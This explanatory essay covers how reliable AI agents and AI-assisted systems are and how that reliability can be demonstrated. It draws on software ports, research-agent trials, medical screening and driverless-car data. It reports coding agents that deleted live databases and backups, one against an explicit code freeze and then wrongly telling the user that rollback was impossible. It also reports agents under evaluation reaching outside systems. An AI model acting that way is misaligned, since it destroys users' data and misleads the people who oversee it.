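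When the full test suite first ran on Bun's servers, 972 of roughly 4,200 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 failed. Versions for several operating systems passed every test and then failed again, according to the record of test runs. All the tests eventually passed on every system, and Sumner reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

Even so, users and developers have found 19 things that worked before the port but not after it. Many involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, one kind of check runs in every build of a Zig program, but its Rust equivalent is left out of release builds. In a case that the tests' million assertions hadn't covered, the agents copied a check that also did some necessary work. Release builds left out that work too, so web pages sometimes stopped updating properly during development.

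The 19 regressions are only those known before the new version's official release, so the true number is probably higher. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, some through work done after the port. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code, its own programming tool, since June 2026, and Willison found the unreleased version's number in his copy of Claude Code. According to Sumner, startup became slightly faster, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

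### Research without a test suite

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when a project has no such reference. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and extra computing power for experiments.

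The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in an endless loop of errors, which didn't happen. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of two and one out of six. They objected to badly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence and unclear writing.

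Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and each also used outside reviewing tools, so lack of feedback wasn't the main problem. In about fifteen rounds of review and revision, the separate reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human authors. For example, both the human and the AI reviewer of the second paper pointed out that the failure of a few hand-designed measures doesn't prove that no measure would work.

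The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This made the papers more honest but left the weak experiments unchanged. It may also have made the writing worse, since one author complained that he could hardly tell what the agent had done because the paper was so hedged. In the model's terms, f was close to zero for the most important faults, and trying to fix them did some damage elsewhere.

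Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to poor priorities. The AI reviews mixed fatal problems with trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a larger budget for the same process probably wouldn't have helped.

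Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had nearly all the same problems. We also don't know how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both papers.

### Output, interventions and quality

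Company records cover far more work than these case studies, but they are less informative about its quality. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents its researchers used became more successful between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

Success here is therefore often the joint work of the agent and the researcher. If 80 percent of such tasks succeeded, fewer than 40 percent succeeded with no intervention. OpenAI says the agents still need a lot of steering, but some of the tasks where researchers intervened might have succeeded anyway. An automatic classifier judged the outcomes, and the company left out tasks whose result was uncertain, which may well include many of those whose quality is hardest to assess.

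*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. In the main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and changes across the company accounted for the rest of the increase. The pull requests didn't get smaller, which they would have if developers had merely split up their work to meet the target.

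Quality didn't obviously suffer. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. But He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer still rose by 40 percent, while all pull requests per developer rose by 80 percent. A manager who has to deal with every failure would therefore be busier, even if the average change was no worse.

Meanwhile, people checked less of the work. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, AI reviewers' coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The steady revert rate is consistent with AI reviewers doing the job adequately, but it could also mean that defects were going unnoticed. He and colleagues read their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality,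 because reverts miss undiscovered defects and code that works but is hard to maintain.

Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for new features. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or ones that the AI had just introduced. But they found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix for the same part of the company's code than a new feature.

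## Actions that cannot be undone, and protection outside the model

Retries, votes and revision work only if somebody or something catches an error before it does harm. A bug in Carlini's compiler did no harm beyond the work needed to fix it, but if an agent deletes the only copy of a company's customer records, trying again will not recover them.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, who proposed reliability amplification, calls a setting low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. All that matters is the average quality of decisions over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If conditions change and the system starts making mistakes, its developers can retrain it before the losses become serious. In a high-stakes setting, a handful of decisions can do grave harm before anyone can respond.

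If one decision can do at most ρ damage, and the system makes k decisions before its developers can correct it, the damage before a correction is at most ρk. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

Suppose an airline's refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day and can pay out up to $500 on each. If accountants review its work weekly, it could lose $35 million before they notice a fault. With a $50 limit and daily reviews, it could lose at most $500,000. A single refund hardly matters to the airline in either case, but the stakes also depend on how many decisions the agent makes and how soon someone reviews them.

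Christiano introduced low stakes as a simpler case for alignment researchers to solve first, but he thinks such settings can still be very risky. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could deteriorate through thousands of small changes. Frequent reviews therefore lower k only if reviewers can recognise a bad decision.

### Five kinds of action

| Action | Time to catch an error before it does harm | Can anyone undo it afterwards? |
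|---|---|---|
| Drafting code | Until release | Yes, by restoring an earlier version |
| Paying a refund | Until the payment goes out | Often, if the customer returns the money |
| Deleting a database | Seconds, unless the system delays the deletion | Only if a separate copy survives |
| Giving a drug dose | Until the patient receives it | Sometimes, with an antidote or other treatment |
| Steering a vehicle in traffic | A second or two | Not after a collision |

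These entries can change. For example, if a bank holds each payment for a day, a clerk has time to stop a mistaken refund. An irreversible action also isn't necessarily serious: nobody can unsend an email, but few emails do much harm.

A company may have to honour what its agent writes. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 case against Air Canada, which established that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents tell people.

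### Staging and rollback

Engineers make many actions reversible by first trying them in a staging environment, a copy of the live system, and by keeping backups so they can roll back to an earlier state.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes to the live system. The agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval, but it also had the access needed to delete the data.

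When Lemkin asked about restoring the database, the agent replied that a rollback wouldn't work. He later recovered the data anyway. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. The deletion had been reversible, but for a while Lemkin thought it was permanent because he had relied on the agent that had just failed.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them. These protections don't depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

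A backup can fail along with the original, the kind of shared failure that the beta-factor model describes. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 erased the live data and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, and caused a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the error began in staging, but an access token with broad permissions let the agent reach the live system. The hosting provider kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data, and a single command could wipe both without confirmation.

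Rollback restores data, but not the 30 hours customers lost. The Princeton researchers still consider rollback especially important for agents that work unattended.

Even testing can have consequences outside the developer's own systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached real computer systems belonging to other organisations. Developers usually treat failures in testing as harmless, and the case for iteration depends on that assumption. An agent that can act on outside systems may need limits as strict during testing as after release.

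### Limits on permissions

Limiting what an agent can do lowers ρ, the cost of its worst decision. Suppose each correct refund saves the airline $5. Of every 100 mistakes the agent makes, 99 cost $45 each and one costs $10,000. The average mistake then costs about $145, and the agent breaks even at a success rate of 96.7 percent. If the payment software refuses any refund above $200, the average mistake costs about $47 and the break-even rate drops to 90.3 percent, even though the agent is no more accurate.

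In exchange, a clerk has to handle legitimate refunds above $200. The software also needs to limit the total paid to each customer, or the agent could still pay out the same $10,000 by mistake in 50 refunds of $200. The limit has to be part of the payment software because an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions, as the Replit case showed.

### Errors that matter even when they are rare

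Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, review how robots and other autonomous systems can use language models that are sometimes wrong. For ordinary errors, they recommend that the system record how often the model has been right and use that record to decide when to consult the model, how much weight to give its answers and how often to check them. Engineers have long treated noisy sensors this way. In one study they describe, an optimiser queried a language model for suggestions only when its own search had stalled, and did so sooner if earlier suggestions had helped. Its solutions scored up to 67 percent higher than those of an optimiser that relied on the model alone.

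Such a system has to keep checking some outputs at random to detect whether the model has got worse, and even then detection is slow. Suppose the model's error rate rises to 1 percent and the system checks 5 percent of outputs. On average, it catches its first error after 2,000 outputs, and by then another 19 errors have got through. That may be acceptable for misfiled emails, but not for drug overdoses.

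For errors that matter even when they are rare, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism that blocks the dangerous action whatever the model proposes. They describe three types:

- A validator examines a plan or a piece of code before anyone uses it, and rejects it if it breaks a rule.
- A filter changes a dangerous command as the system carries it out, for example by slowing a robot's arm.
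- A runtime monitor watches the system at work and hands control to a fallback before the system does something dangerous.

In a 2023 experiment that illustrates the validator, GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. Only 40 of its first 100 plans were valid. A separate program checked each plan against the rules and reported any errors to GPT-4, and after revision 88 were valid. A robot that carries out only the plans this program accepts will never carry out an invalid one, however bad the model is at planning.

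GPT-4 was a much weaker check on its own work. In another part of the experiment, it judged 100 plans, accepting 38 of the 45 invalid ones and rejecting one of the 55 valid ones. Its approval therefore raised the chance that a plan was valid from 55 to only 59 percent. Newer models would probably judge better, but the separate program's guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is.

The protective mechanism can be much simpler than the model. For example, if an AI system sets the doses for a hospital's drug pumps, each pump can refuse to exceed a fixed maximum. Engineers can test that one rule far more thoroughly than they can test the AI. If the AI proposes a dose above the maximum once in 1,000 times, and the pump fails to block one in 1,000 of those, patients receive such an overdose about once in a million doses. The two components each have three nines of reliability against this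 particular error, and together they have six.

The protection covers only the rule that somebody wrote down. The pump would still deliver a dose that is too low, or the right dose of the wrong drug. It could also fail together with the AI. If the maximum dose depends on the patient's weight, and the pump and the AI both take that weight from the same incorrect record, the pump may allow the overdose. Samani and Atkeson likewise note that a filter can block only violations that its model of the system can predict.

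In traffic, the mechanism also has to act early. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 28 metres in a second, so a monitor that waits until a collision is almost certain acts too late. The fallback has to be safe too. A pump can usually stop and sound an alarm, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway creates a new danger.

### Handing over uncertain cases

Many requirements have no validator. No program can check which of two bowls a person meant when they asked a robot to fetch "the bowl". An agent can still make fewer errors by handing uncertain cases to a person, if it tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

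Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases and gets 90 percent of them right. It makes 10 errors in the 5,000 cases it is most confident about, 40 in the next 2,000, 400 in the next 2,000 and 550 in the last 1,000. People who take over cases from the agent get 2 percent of them wrong.

| Cases handed over | Errors among the cases the agent keeps | Errors by people | Success rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
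| None | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 20 | 95.3% |
| 3,000 | 50 of 7,000 (0.7%) | 60 | 98.9% |
| 5,000 | 10 of 5,000 (0.2%) | 100 | 98.9% |
| All | None | 200 | 98% |

Handing 3,000 cases to people gives a better result than either the agent or the people could achieve alone. Handing over another 2,000 improves the agent's own record but doesn't improve the system's results, because people get those cases wrong just as often as the agent does. The agent should hand over a case only when a person is more likely to get it right, by enough to justify the labour.

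The whole system is still far from 99.99 percent, because people make 20 errors in the first 1,000 cases they take. Most of the gain disappears if the agent can't tell which cases are hard, and most models in the Princeton airline tests couldn't. If the agent handed over 3,000 cases at random, the system would reach only 92.4 percent.

Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a system in which a language model suggests several actions for a robot and scores each one. The developers first run it on example instructions for which they know the correct action, and set a confidence threshold that the correct action's score is guaranteed to reach with a chosen probability. For each new instruction, the robot keeps every action that scores above the threshold. If only one remains, the robot takes that action. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

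The standard formula for this method, called conformal prediction, requires at least nine examples for a 90 percent guarantee and at least 9,999 for a 99.99 percent guarantee. With exactly 9,999, the threshold has to be as low as the lowest score any correct action received in those examples, so the robot might ask for help much of the time. The guarantee is also an average over instructions like the examples, so it doesn't cover a new kitchen with unfamiliar objects.

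### People as the last check

Someone reviewing an agent's answer, unlike someone taking over a case, has already seen the agent's recommendation and may follow it even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 aviation study in which people followed automated advice they would not have thought of themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

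Omissions may be even harder to catch than wrong statements, which at least give the reviewer something to question. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), people pay less attention to what they have automated, so a doctor is unlikely to find a hazard that the AI left out of its report.

Reviewers also get less practice at catching mistakes as the agent improves. Someone who reviews 50 cases a day from an agent that is right 90 percent of the time sees five mistakes a day. At 99.99 percent, they see one mistake in about 200 working days, and have to spot it after approving nearly 10,000 correct results.

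A better agent can therefore improve the whole system less than expected. If the agent's success rate rises from 90 to 99 percent but the reviewer catches only 50 percent of its errors instead of 90 percent, the system's failure rate only halves, from 1 to 0.5 percent. An employer can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the real cases, which also gives reviewers more errors to find.

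*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

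It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. When people were better alone, working with AI raised performance above either. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered it. Two tasks from one study show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, human review becomes less useful as AI becomes better than the reviewers at the task. But the experiments measured average performance, usually without weighting errors by how much harm they do. A reviewer who wrongly overrules many harmless decisions could still be worth employing if they stop one disaster.

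Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited only small samples, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

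Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the division of work may not have caused the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies from the 2024 review and found tentative evidence that combinations also did better when participants learned whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated with better combined results when participants got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. Reviewers who never learn how cases turned out have little chance of discovering when the AI is unreliable.

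### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

One of the best-tested divisions of work between AI and people comes from Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard method or screening with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

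In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2 percent of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, but the radiologists were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading. The software failed for 342 examinations, which got the standard double reading.

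The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports these results. The table combines them with the earlier figures and with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

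| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. This range rules out an increase of more than 20 percent, which was the standard the researchers had set in advance for accepting the new method.

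Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial can't yet show how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

If we count false alarms and interval cancers as failures, both methods had a success rate of about 98.4 percent per woman, which is below two nines (99 percent). This rate barely reflects the improvement in finding cancers because false alarms far outnumber interval cancers. A false alarm causes anxiety and takes up time, but doctors can correct it with further tests, whereas a missed cancer may grow for two years before the next screening. Some interval cancers may have been impossible to see at the time, so they may not all be reading errors.

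The AI decided where a second reading was most useful, but radiologists made the final decision on whether to recall each woman. They recalled only 39 percent of the women in the AI's highest-risk group, which Hernström and colleagues take as evidence that human judgement kept false alarms down. The trial used one AI product with one manufacturer's mammography machines, and most of the radiologists were very experienced, so other clinics may get different results.

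It also didn't test AI without a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that another study, ScreenTrustCAD, did, and that AI alone found about 2 percent fewer cancers than standard reading, a difference small enough to count as non-inferior. The radiologists in MASAI may therefore have contributed more by dismissing false alarms than by finding cancers the program had missed.

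## How a very low failure rate can be demonstrated

The rarer a failure is, the more cases a test must include to measure its rate. The MASAI trial included about 106,000 women but couldn't establish whether AI support reduced interval cancers, because fewer than two in a thousand women had one.

### The number of trials

A system with success rate p passes n independent trials in a row with probability pⁿ. If a system that succeeds 99 percent of the time would pass a test less than once in 20 attempts, and ours passes, we can claim with 95 percent confidence that ours does better than 99 percent. Setting pⁿ to 0.05 gives the number of trials needed when there are no failures:

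n = ln 0.05 / ln p.

When failures are rare, the required length of a failure-free test is roughly three divided by the failure rate. A test that allows some failures has to be longer.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
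| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

A system needs to be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that succeeds 99.999 percent of the time has only about a three in four chance of getting through 29,956 trials without a failure.

Thirty thousand trials may be practical if a computer can run and grade them. If a person needs 15 minutes to judge each result, grading takes about 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

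The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the system's real work, that the grading is correct and that the system doesn't change afterwards. An AI company that replaces its model has a new system, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again at zero. Even a bug fix creates this problem, because it can introduce a new fault. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that such a fault could make the system less reliable by any amount. It also notes that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, so a test result applies only to the conditions of the test.

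### What AI benchmarks can establish

Current benchmarks are too small to demonstrate high reliability, even for an agent that makes no mistakes. The next table shows what a perfect score on each benchmark would establish with 95 percent confidence if the tasks were a random sample of real work.

| Benchmark | Different tasks | Success rate that a perfect score would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton's airline tasks | 26 | 89% |
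| GAIA | 165 | 98.2% |
| METR's time-horizon tasks | about 230 | 98.7% |

METR typically runs each task eight times, but this doesn't solve the problem because the extra runs mostly add information about the same tasks. Many of the tasks also resemble one another. They belong to about 80 families, and if we count each family as a single trial, a perfect score would establish only 96 percent reliability.

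Only a fraction of METR's tasks fall in any one length band. In the METR note, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band, which is almost exactly what the formula gives. By the same formula, measuring a 99.99 percent horizon would require about 30,000 in each band.

Benchmark tasks aren't a random sample of real work either. According to Kwa, benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Such benchmarks are useful for tracking progress, but they are a poor measure of how often an agent fails on the routine requests that make up most of its work. Performance also varies with the type of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for its software tasks.

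Grading errors also limit how low a failure rate can be demonstrated. Kwa says that the share of broken, unfair or wrongly labelled tasks has to be far below 1 percent to measure a 99 percent horizon. If 2 percent of tasks were faulty, all models' scores could level off at 98 percent, and METR would estimate their 99 percent horizons as zero.

Existing benchmarks often exceed that limit. Nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks had faults, and tests rejected valid patches for almost 4 percent of the software issues that METR examined. Even in *OEIS Open*, where a proof assistant checks the proofs, about 1 percent of the conjectures were defective.

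A task's recorded length can also be wrong. METR estimates that 80 percent of its researchers' guesses about task length are within a factor of four of the true value. If a task that actually takes an hour is in the 15-minute band, a model that fails it appears unreliable on short tasks. These errors matter most at high success rates, where a few failures decide the result.

When a good agent appears to fail, someone can recheck the few failures and remove the faulty tasks. Wrong results that the grader passes are harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to look at them. If a grader misses half of all failures, 29,956 trials without a recorded failure establish only 99.98 percent reliability, not 99.99 percent.

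### Targets that testing can't reach

Testing a system against aviation's targets would take far longer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers a flight-control system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. A tester would wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

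Using data from six programs, Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could shorten the wait by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would reach the target, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

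Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns on a smaller scale. In tests of a military-style command and control system, a twelvefold increase in total testing time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

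Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a failure-free record is worth to someone with no other information. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. We need to have seen 9,999 hours without a failure before we can give it a 99.99 percent chance of surviving the next hour, and a billion hours without a failure before we can give it an even chance of surviving a billion more.

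Butler and Finelli identified an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, reaching their target takes about 16 months of testing. They considered this irrelevant to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but some AI agents are closer to one input a day. An agent that makes one important decision a day can be tested on thousands of simulated decisions a day, if the simulation is realistic and somebody can grade the agent's answers.

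In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that grades it could be trusted. They rejected the view, which others had attributed to them, that no software could ever be shown to do better than some fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can feasibly collect.

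### Evidence besides testing

A developer can also point to good engineering practice, a successful history or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini accept all three as evidence but argue that each supports a weaker claim than developers would like.

Suppose a company has used the same method on n earlier systems, and all of them met their reliability targets. For someone who starts with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next system will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 percent after ten successes. The calculation assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

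A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. It can establish that a program follows its specification but not that the specification fits the world, just as Lean can check a proof of a theorem but not whether the formal statement captures what was meant. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An engineer who wants to claim a million hours between failures after 1,000 hours of testing must have been almost as confident in that figure before the test.

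Standards bodies have dealt with this difficulty in different ways. According to Littlewood and Strigini, aviation's limit on catastrophic failures didn't cover software faults. The industry's guidelines instead prescribed careful development and documentation, because their drafters didn't trust any method of estimating such low probabilities. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that *IEC 61508*, the standard for safety equipment, recommends statistical testing but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

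British nuclear regulators were more cautious. In guidelines from the early 1990s, they told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers could therefore claim at most 99.99 percent reliability for the software, and a plant that needed more had to get it from separate protection.

Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends planning for this problem at the design stage. A system is much easier to analyse when it has few interacting parts and their failures affect one another in simple ways. This favours giving the drug pump a fixed maximum dose over having a second AI model review the first one's doses. The second model might catch more kinds of error, but it would be harder to determine how many.

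### Does redundancy make proof cheaper?

If a task needs only one of two components to succeed, and each fails 1 percent of the time, the pair would succeed 99.99 percent of the time if the failures were independent. Demonstrating 99 percent reliability takes 299 trials for each component, or 598 in all. Demonstrating 99.99 percent for the pair directly takes 29,956. Redundancy therefore appears to reduce the number of trials needed by a factor of 50.

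Needing fewer trials depends on the assumption that the two components fail independently, which the 598 trials do not test. If the second component fails on every input that the first fails on, both can still pass their own tests, but the pair is only 99 percent reliable. Ruling this out by random testing requires counting how often the two fail together, which takes the full 29,956 trials.

Butler and Finelli describe how a long test can mislead. Suppose each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about once in ten billion hours. But suppose shared errors cause joint failures once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, so engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Experiments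 like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence when joint failures are common enough to observe, but they can't confirm it at the much lower failure rates that aviation requires.

Redundancy can still make testing less expensive. Suppose an AI model drafts answers that a human reviewer will check in use, and a program can cheaply identify the wrong drafts during testing. At an error rate of 1 percent, 30,000 drafts contain about 300 errors. If the reviewer catches all of them when they are mixed in with correct drafts, we can claim that the reviewer misses fewer than 1 percent of such errors. The model still has to produce 30,000 drafts, but the reviewer only has to check the errors and some of the correct drafts. Planted errors could save even more, but only if they are as hard for the reviewer to catch as real ones.

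A simple safeguard can provide a different kind of saving, which Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby analysed in 2010. Careful development is better evidence that a safeguard has no faults at all than that it has some particular failure rate. Suppose the main system fails with probability q, and engineers think there is a chance π that the safeguard contains any fault. If the safeguard is perfect, the whole system never fails. If it isn't, the worst case is that it fails every time the main system does. The chance of failure is therefore at most

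q × π.

With q and π both at 1 percent, the bound is 0.01 percent. It requires only that the main system's failure rate be independent of whether the safeguard is perfect, not that the two fail independently. A 200-line program that enforces a maximum dose might plausibly be perfect, but a language model could not plausibly be.

A π of 1 percent is hard to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, justifying it would take 98 similar safeguards, all faultless. The figure also describes our uncertainty about one design, so it doesn't average out over time. If the design has a fault, every pump that uses it has the same fault.

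### Miles without a death

Attempts to demonstrate that an AI system rarely fails are best documented for driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the sample-size formula to American roads, where 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

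That is the best case. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving if the cars were as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe before release by test-driving them.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo's estimates that demonstrating safety takes billions of miles, because those estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes that uses exact probabilities for small counts. Under this method, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles to show that its rate is below the national rate, and a fleet with ten needs about 1.6 billion.

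Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven far enough to test these predictions. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. We can calculate the totals for the broad crash categories from the differences and percentages it publishes.

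| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
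| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo would complete about 99.9993 percent of ten-mile trips without an injury crash, compared with 99.996 percent for the human benchmark. Injury crashes are common enough that Waymo has the data to support its figure.

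Waymo compares its cars with ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding those vehicles' motorway driving. It takes their crashes from police records and adjusts for the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82 to about 74 percent.

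Other differences are harder to correct. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, the company says that its cities lack snow and that it cannot match human and Waymo driving by time of day. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human group includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. This objection matters more to whether Waymo drives better than an attentive person in a new car than to whether its cars cause fewer injuries than the traffic they replace.

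The injury figures may also look too good because some of the cars were empty and had nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. But airbag deployments, which depend much less on the number of passengers, fell by the same 82 percent.

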